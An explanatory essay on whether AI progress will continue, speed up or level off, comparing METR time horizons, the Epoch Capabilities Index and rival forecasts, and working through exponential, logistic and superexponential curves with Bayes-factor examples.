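# Is it reasonable to expect AI progress to continue or speed up? How to judge the dispute from the evidence

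## What the two sides disagree about

AI systems have become far more capable since 2019, when OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could barely produce a coherent paragraph. By 2026 the best models could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours. Nearly everyone who follows the field agrees that AI has improved, but they disagree about whether capabilities will keep growing at the recent rate, grow faster, or level off.

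In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the boldest of these forecasts into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Many of the better-informed sceptics accept the first view but doubt the second.

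Evidence published in November 2026 was mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that recent progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was roughly twice as fast as before. Later that month, OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar metric, according to Mother Jones.

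### Pace is a separate question from outcome

In this dispute, an "optimistic" forecast is that AI capabilities will keep growing at the recent rate or faster. The word refers only to pace, which can confuse newcomers because many of the people who expect the fastest progress dread it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the clearest case of people who expect rapid AI progress but are worried by it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, a company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, described himself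 as "scared, sad, and angry" about the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more mixed. It says that AI that can build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, but could also raise the risk of humans losing control.

The commentator Richard Hanania, who doubts the fast forecasts, groups people who expect unlimited prosperity with people who expect the end of the world. He is right to do so on the question of pace, because both expect fast progress. People who expect slow progress may also welcome it or regret it, and neither attitude is evidence for or against the forecast.

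### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the ECI

AI progress is hard to measure over many years because models soon master each benchmark (a standard test), and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR addressed this problem in 2025. METR's researchers pooled three sets of tasks, from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. They rated each task by how long it takes a human expert, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time.

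That length is the model's time horizon. GPT-4's was about five minutes, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about five minutes. GPT-2's was two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, released in early 2025, was 50 minutes. Time horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, so a model with a one-hour horizon may take far less than an hour, or longer, to do the same task.

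An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required, so a quoted horizon is incomplete without it. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the horizon of the best AI in April 2026 at about 17 hours, counting tasks done at least half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam says the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model of early 2026, drops to four hours if the bar is 80% success. The tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

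Once time horizons reached around 17 hours, METR's task set no longer had problems hard enough to measure the best models reliably. Forecasters now rely more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, which lets forecasters compare models that never took the same tests. Such a score depends somewhat on which benchmarks it combines. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, but came out three points behind on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

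ECI points have no natural unit, but Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success among the models METR tested. A model ten points ahead of another should therefore handle tasks about four times as long. METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, when it studied the company.

### Why a straight line on these charts means exponential growth

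Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. One Useful Thing counts eight doublings of the time horizon between GPT-4 and the end of METR's measurements, starting from a four-minute task. That takes the horizon to 1,024 minutes, or just over 17 hours. On an ordinary chart, the last doubling would take up half the height and the first would be invisible.

On a logarithmic chart equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. If every doubling takes the same time, the points climb by the same amount at regular intervals, and that is a straight line. In symbols, a horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every d months follows

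H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second expression is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) converts METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Tenfold growth a year would require a doubling about every 3.6 months.

The ECI needs no logarithmic axis because, under Naam's rule of thumb, the score already rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task a model can do. Every 5 points doubles the horizon, so if the index rose by 15 points in a year, the horizon would grow eightfold. A model series that gains points at a steady rate is therefore improving exponentially in the length of task it can do.

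In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) plotted the combined revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic chart and found it "pretty linear". But the yearly figures show growth speeding up, from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration came from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even with each company growing at a steady rate.

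### Three families of trajectory

An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and approaches a ceiling. Epidemics are the standard example: cases multiply until the virus begins to run short of people to infect. The usual formula, the logistic curve, is

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half of L and begins to flatten. Long before t₀ the formula gives almost the same values as a pure exponential.

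Growth is superexponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so a forecaster who uses such a curve also has to say at what point growth will stop following it.

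The table compares invented examples of the three, with each figure given as a multiple of the starting horizon. The S-curve levels off at 32 times the start, and the steady exponential doubles every four months.

| Months elapsed | S-curve | Steady exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 11 | 16 | 29 |
| 24 | 22 | 64 | about 415 |

The three are hard to tell apart after eight months but very different after two years, which is a large part of why intelligent people can look at the same chart and disagree so strongly.

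Among those who expect a slowdown, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that the time horizon would soon flatten. This is according to a hostile account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in spring 2026, put artificial general intelligence, demandingly defined, at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That forecast doesn't give a rate of progress, but it is hard to reconcile with many more years at the recent pace. Hanania regards AI as a "normal technology" and trusts market indicators over capability graphs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have argued that METR's graph cannot support any predictions about future systems, and Marcus offers no rival curve.

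Naam's view falls somewhere between a slowdown and steady exponential progress. He accepts that AI is impressive and improving, but argues from company data that the tasks it can handle in real work are much shorter than the benchmark curves imply, and that it is improving more slowly than they imply.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is the best-known defender of the steady exponential, at least as a default. He says that if we knew nothing about the causes of the trend, we should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. This view allows for changes of pace. *METR Time Horizons* expected the fast growth of recent years to fall back to a slower exponential in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

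The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to accelerate because AI systems will speed up the research behind their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field weekly, leans the same way with less confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if development continues unchecked.

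People who expect AI progress to speed up also disagree among themselves about the shape of the trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the time-horizon trend should be, and that predictions can differ vastly depending on this choice. They added that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

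The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Hanania looks at markets, Naam at tasks inside AI companies, and the AI Futures Project at benchmark trends and how much AI speeds up researchers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. People who accept every data point on METR's chart can still disagree about the future if some of them think the chart measures the wrong thing.

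### What "unreasonable" can mean

People on each side call the other side's belief unreasonable, and the word covers at least three complaints.

The most serious criticism of a belief is that it is incoherent, meaning that it contradicts itself or something else its holder believes. Logic and arithmetic are enough to check this. For example, the AI Futures Project's second milestone is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Those tasks include AI research, so nobody can consistently think this milestone is more likely by the end of 2027 than the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues give the milestone a 35–65% chance by then, and each of them is consistent on this point if their own probability for the SAR is at least as high.

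Extrapolations can also contradict each other. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in spring 2026. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times the world's current annual output. Someone who expects that growth to continue, and also expects the world economy to keep growing at 3 or 4% a year, has to give up one of those beliefs, but this calculation doesn't settle which one is wrong.

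Naam complains that the fast forecasts, even if coherent, lack support from the evidence. He says forecasters built their models before anyone had detailed data from inside the companies, and should update them now that such data exist. On that view, the same forecast could be reasonable in 2025 and unreasonable in November 2026. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar complaint from the other side, saying that people who expect the trend to stop short of some alarming level should offer either a model of its causes or a reason to reject the default. To test the complaint, one has to find observations that the rival forecasts predict differently and check them.

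A forecast is overconfident when its probability is too extreme, whether it predicts fast or slow progress. Zvi calls it "a clear mistake" to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, and he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He could be right about both. His criticism doesn't necessarily apply to an expert whose median date is 2050, since that expert could still give 2027 a chance of several percent. Judging overconfidence takes many forecasts, because it requires checking whether, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance actually happen. A single outcome is much weaker evidence, though a SAR in 2027 would count heavily against someone who had given it a 1% chance and only slightly against someone who had given it 45%.

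Judging the dispute requires first stating the rival forecasts precisely enough for evidence to distinguish them, then comparing the curves and choosing a default expectation for when the causes are unknown. The next steps are to examine the causes, including AI's contribution to its own development, and to check benchmarks against real work. The final steps are to review the forecasters' track records and then decide how much informed disagreement should lower anyone's confidence.

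## Stating the rival forecasts so that evidence can separate them

"AI will keep improving fast" fits almost any future because it has no measure or date. To be testable, a forecast needs a quantity, a date, a threshold, a probability, and the conditions under which it applies. For example, one forecaster might give a 70% chance that METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of 2027, provided nobody has halted the training of leading models for more than three months. Another, who thinks progress is levelling off, might give the same event 10%. The two can agree in advance on how to judge whose forecast was closer.

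### Filling in the blanks

The quantity being forecast causes the most trouble, because people use one word for several things. Zvi points out that "timelines" can mean the time until a particular capability arrives, until it affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change course, or until everyone dies.

Even "time horizon" is ambiguous, because the figure depends on which tasks are measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its figures on over a hundred software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam looked at real tasks inside OpenAI and got an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes. All of these figures could be correct. If one person says AI can work alone for days and another says only for a quarter of an hour,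 they may disagree only about which tasks matter.

A forecast year is ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether it is, for example, a mode or a median. The modal year is the most likely one, while the median is the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. For someone who thinks an event may well come soon but could also take decades, the median falls later than the mode. According to Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared its old modal years with its new medians, and so overstated how much the forecasters had changed their minds.

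Wording the threshold carefully doesn't always prevent misunderstandings. For a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about a "3X acceleration" of AI progress. They defined it by the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Judging by the reasons they gave, some participants still seem to have understood the question differently. It probably helps to describe a few borderline cases and ask each forecaster which ones would count.

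Making a forecast precise enough to test can take a lot of work. In its official forecast, for example, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It didn't specify what a system would have to do to count as a match. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, works out what would have to be true for the prediction to be right, and then gives it a chance of about 6%. "Expect" normally implies a chance above 50%, so the two sides disagreed widely about the same event, and early 2027 was close enough to settle the disagreement.

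### What the published forecasts predict

News stories often group forecasts of different events together as AGI forecasts. One is the expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones inside AI companies, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, has one question on "weakly general AI" and another on the "first general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* gives the criteria for both questions, and Longterm Wiki reproduces the text of the second.

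| Milestone | What has to be true | Conditions, and who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel has to agree that it exists; the median year assumes this happens before 2100 |
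| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | A hypothetical choice, so observers have to infer the answer |
| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown; also a hypothetical choice |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a set of tests that includes SAT maths at the 75th percentile and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Public demonstrations |
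| First general AI system | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and the assembly of a model car | Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.

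A SAR in 2027 would not by itself contradict the panel's forecast. Such a system only has to be good at AI research, so it could be bad at legal work or cost fifty times as much as a person. Even a system that met the panel's definition would not count until most of the panel agreed that it did.

The AI Futures Project's other milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is much harder to reconcile with the panel's forecast, and most of the disagreement remains even when the terms are defined precisely. Beating top human experts is a higher bar for ability than the panel's 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of a less capable system by 2039. For both forecasts to be right, a system able to do all white-collar work would probably have to stay too expensive, or go unrecognised, for more than a decade.

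The condition about slowdowns can also make one person's opinion sound like two conflicting forecasts. Suppose someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows development, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. They can truthfully say both that a SAR is likely in 2027 if nobody slows development and that it probably won't happen that year.

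The Automated Coder is an earlier milestone than the SAR because it covers writing software but not deciding what research to do. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. A company could meet the definition while its human engineers still contributed a great deal, as long as losing them would hurt it less than losing the AI.

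Metaculus's tests are much easier to observe than a company's hypothetical preferences, but they measure something different. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI could be able to do remote jobs long before it passes the model car test. But the tests don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote work.

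The expert panel also made forecasts on METR's scale, which makes its view of the pace clearer. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which requires a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.23 doublings, or one every 39 months over the four years to the end of 2030.

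Together, the answers imply that growth would keep its old seven-month pace until December 2026 and then slow by a factor of more than five. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave 3.5 hours and 2028, which implies a doubling roughly every 20 months after 2026. The medians may again come from different people, but anyone who holds both views needs a reason to expect growth to slow so sharply.

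### How strongly one observation favours a forecast

The Bayes factor measures how far an observation should move someone between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

Bayes factor = P(observation | A) / P(observation | B).

Multiplying the prior odds of A against B by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

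The following example is illustrative. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Three forecasters predict the figure 12 months later:

- with a doubling every 7 months, 3.1 × 2^(12/7) = 3.1 × 3.28 ≈ 10.17 hours
- with a doubling every 4 months, 3.1 × 2^(12/4) = 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours
- with growth levelling off, say, 5 hours.

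Suppose METR measures 12 hours. This is closest to the first forecast, but how strongly it favours that forecast depends on how noisy the measurement is. Assume the noise is log-normal, so the logarithm of the measured horizon follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the predicted one. "Noise of a factor of 2" then means that about two-thirds of measurements would fall between half and twice the prediction.

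It is easiest to count distances in doublings. The reading of 12 hours is log₂(12/10.17) ≈ 0.24 doublings above the 7-month path and log₂(24.8/12) ≈ 1.05 doublings below the 4-month path. The height of a bell curve at distance d from its centre is proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), where s is the size of the noise, here also in doublings. Dividing one height by the other gives

Bayes factor = e^((1.05² − 0.24²) / 2s²) ≈ e^(1.04 / 2s²).

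With noise of a factor of 2, s is 1, so the Bayes factor is e^0.52, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the 7-month path. With noise of a factor of 1.3, s is log₂(1.3) ≈ 0.38 and s² is about 0.143, which raises the exponent to 3.63 and the Bayes factor to about 38 to 1. By the same calculation, the Bayes factor for the 7-month path over levelling off is about 2.2 to 1 with the larger noise and about 215 to 1 with the smaller.

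Someone might begin 80% confident in the 4-month path and 20% confident in the 7-month path. A reading of 12 hours should lower their confidence in the 4-month path to about 70% if the noise is larger, and to about 10% if it is smaller. People who disagree about how noisy the measurement is can therefore reason correctly from the same number to very different conclusions. The larger noise is plausible, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut one model's 50% horizon by 40%.

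Waiting longer makes the evidence much stronger, because the exponent in the likelihood ratio grows with the square of the gap between the forecasts. The 7-month and 4-month paths are about 1.3 doublings apart after one year and 2.6 after two. Even with noise of a factor of 2, a reading exactly on the 7-month path would favour that path over the 4-month one by about 2.3 to 1 after one year and 27 to 1 after two.

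### What each trajectory predicts for late 2027

A forecast for late 2027 needs a measure that people will still be using then, and AI models keep outgrowing their tests. One such test asks models questions they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra is already close to the limit of what the test's tasks can measure, so next year's models will probably be beyond it.

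METR's time horizon is still in use for now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relying partly on The Information's reporting, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. According to the same article, the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

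Epoch AI still updates the ECI, and OpenAI calculates its own version. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rate of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's since late 2024.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a third usable measure, an estimate of how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

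The table extends these figures by 12 months. "Levelling off" here means half the recent pace, and "speeding up" means twice the recent pace. These definitions serve only to make the comparison concrete.

| Measure | Levelling off | Steady | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, starting from one work week | about 3 work weeks | about 10 work weeks | about 100 work weeks |
| ECI, points gained since November 2026 | 7–8 | 14–16 | 28–33 |
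| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, starting from 35% | about 62% | about 83% | about 98% |

A success rate can't go above 100%, so the last row extends the trend in the odds of success, which rose 3.6-fold in seven months. This is a modelling choice, and a straight line through the two percentages would instead put the steady forecast at 73%.

The forecasts differ most on the time horizon, but METR would struggle to confirm the most dramatic one, a hundred work weeks. Someone has to estimate how long each task takes a human, and these tasks would take about two years. If that forecast came true, METR would most likely report only that the best model is beyond the range of its test, which would still count against levelling off.

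The ECI is more practical for telling steady growth from acceleration, since the forecasts are at least 12 points apart. OpenAI's success rates separate levelling off from steady growth fairly well, but their forecasts for steady growth and acceleration are close together. The success rates also depend on which jobs employees give the agents. If employees hand over harder work as the models improve, progress will look slower than it is.

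Some useful tests don't yet have a trend to extend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Forecasters can still state the probability that some model will meet that standard by the end of 2027. Naam and the AI Futures Project would presumably give quite different probabilities, so this is a good question to ask them.

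The arrival of a SAR would only partly separate these trajectories. One of Lifland and colleagues' simpler models assumes that progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, and it still predicts a SAR by the end of 2027. Under that model, a SAR next year would be strong evidence against levelling off but wouldn't help much in telling whether growth had been steady or had sped up.

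### Forecasts that evidence can't touch

Some forecasts are compatible with anything that might happen. "Progress will hit a wall eventually" is one, and "superintelligence is coming soon" is another if nobody specifies when "soon" ends. Forecasting an S-curve without specifying its ceiling has the same problem, because the forecaster can raise the ceiling each time a new model beats it. Forecasters who assume no "substantial" slowdown need to specify whether a laboratory's pause of a few weeks would count. Otherwise, they can blame any missed date on a slowdown.

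The forecast behind the test of answers without written reasoning was much better because it gave numbers and dates. The researchers predicted that models' time horizons on such questions could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, they found that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, so progress had clearly been faster than they expected.

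Forecasters can also move the threshold after seeing results, often without intending to cheat. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that people define AGI differently, and that the same person often uses different definitions at different times. An apparent change in someone's forecast may therefore be a change in what they mean by AGI.

Changing a threshold can be reasonable if the forecaster announces it. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo openly lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. In August Lifland and colleagues went further and switched to a different measure, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. It is best to keep scoring the old forecast on its original terms alongside the new one, because otherwise forecasters could avoid ever being marked wrong by revising their forecasts.

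The most common mistake is to treat an observation as support for one forecast when all the forecasts predicted it. All three forecasters in the worked example expected the time horizon to rise from 3.1 hours, so learning only that it had risen would favour none of them. Much of the daily news about AI is like this. A new benchmark record has a Bayes factor close to 1 unless one side expected no record or a much smaller improvement.

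Even a surprising benchmark result may not distinguish between rival forecasts of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it also notes that someone can expect the same scores and still have longer timelines, because they think benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A test on real work might settle their dispute, but another benchmark score won't.

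METR's November report on Anthropic separated some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, a rival model that had given such a speed-up a 20% chance gains a Bayes factor of more than 5 over theirs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi says he was not surprised himself and made only minor updates. How much credit he deserves depends on the probability he gave to a speed-up this large before the report came out.

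## Telling an S-curve from an exponential

An S-curve starts out almost the same as an exponential, so anyone who says AI progress is levelling off has to show that the two curves already differ by enough to measure. A group at the University of Pennsylvania made such a claim in February 2026, and later models soon provided a test of it. Some algebra shows how hard the claim was to support.

### How far an S-curve falls below its early exponential

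With K for the ceiling and r for the early growth rate (L and k in the earlier formula), the logistic curve is

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Long before the inflection point t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 gives the exponential that the curve starts out on, here called E:

E = K · e^(r(t − t₀)).

In terms of E, the logistic curve is h = E / (1 + E/K), which rearranges to

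(E − h) / E = h / K.

The fraction by which the S-curve falls short of its early exponential always equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

The growth rate drops by the same fraction, from r to r(1 − h/K). The table applies both rules to a time horizon that starts out doubling every seven months.

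| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the early exponential | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 25% | 9.3 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | none |

Twenty-two months before the inflection point, the doubling time has lengthened by less than a month, and METR's measurements are too noisy to show a change that small. The S-curve is then only 10%, or 0.15 doublings, below the exponential. Even with noise of a factor of 1.3, the smaller of the two levels in the earlier worked example, a reading exactly on the S-curve would be just 1.08 times as likely under the S-curve as under the exponential. At the inflection point the gap is a full doubling, and such a reading would be 33 times as likely under the S-curve with the same noise, but only 1.6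 times as likely with noise of a factor of 2.

Even these figures make the two curves look easier to tell apart than they are, because they apply only if the forecaster already knows the early exponential. In practice, forecasters have to estimate it from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can account for much of the shortfall.

A bend can also come from the scale on which METR measures progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI ability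 improved at a steady rate, the time horizon would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then more slowly, and someone could mistake the slowdown for the start of a plateau.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose an exponential trend has reached 12 hours and doubles every four months. An S-curve with the same early growth but a ceiling of 120 hours would now be at 10.9 hours, and one with a ceiling of 1,200 hours would be at 11.9. No existing test could distinguish these curves now. Two years later, the S-curves would be at 104 and 468 hours, and the exponential at 768.

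*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using the damping term, the part of the equation that slows growth. In a logistic curve this term is (1 − h/K), where h is the current level and K is the ceiling. It starts near 1 and falls to 0 as h approaches K. Early data, collected while the term is still close to 1, contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about K. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate K but not the early growth rate.

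The logistic formula also assumes a particular kind of damping, which may be wrong. In one example, the damping term stays at 1 until growth reaches half the ceiling, then starts to fall. Up to that point the curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then could not reveal the ceiling. When someone fits a logistic curve to early data to estimate a ceiling, much of the estimate comes from the choice of formula.

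Even when the formula is right, the estimates can be poor. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* simulates a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. Standard curve-fitting software failed to find a solution from 16 slightly noisy points between times −5 and −2, or from points running up to the inflection point. It succeeded with points up to time 2, when the true curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, but the estimated ceilings still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

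This simulation probably exaggerates the difficulty for time horizons. Its noise had a fixed size of 5% of the ceiling, so it was much larger than the earliest values, whereas errors in METR's measurements are roughly proportional to the horizon. But more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. A commenter who tried 10,000 points from the early part of a logistic curve could estimate its growth rate well but not its ceiling.

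The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues note that S-curve forecasts typically place the inflection point close to the present. When they simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in, the estimated inflection point stayed near the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. An estimated inflection point near the present is therefore only weak evidence that growth is slowing.

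### Why epidemics are hard to forecast too

Castro, Ares and colleagues (*Predictability*, *PNAS*, 2020) found that they could not reliably forecast the turning point of Spain's first wave of COVID-19, even though scientists understand how infections spread and what eventually stops them. That understanding should make epidemics easier to forecast than AI. The researchers used a model that grouped people as susceptible, confined at home, infected, or recovered or dead, and fitted it to the daily count of active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a strict lockdown.

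The model fit the past data well but put the chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak at only 26%. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. The tightening may be why they peaked, so the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. But its 95% range included both flattening and continued exponential growth, so it was little help in predicting when cases would peak.

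Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, the range of possible futures was still very wide, because the effects of small differences in the estimated parameters grow exponentially along with the epidemic. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

They also showed that a curve can bend sharply without approaching a peak. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak turns a fast exponential into a slower one. With the middle values from their fit to the March data, cases at first double every 1.7 days and eventually every 31 days (calculated from their published parameters). During the transition, the curve looks much like one that is about to level off, but cases would keep rising until much later, when too few people were left to infect.

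AI progress could slow in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* expected a return to a slower exponential, which might look like the top of an S-curve for a year or more. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to seven, that would be good evidence of a slowdown, but no evidence yet of a ceiling.

### The Wharton curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth METR had reported was not exponential. People often call this the Wharton paper because two of the three work at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published.

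Only three of the 15 models, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, came out after that date, so the evidence that growth had started to flatten rested largely on three points. The inflection point was also close to the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put it even if growth were not slowing.

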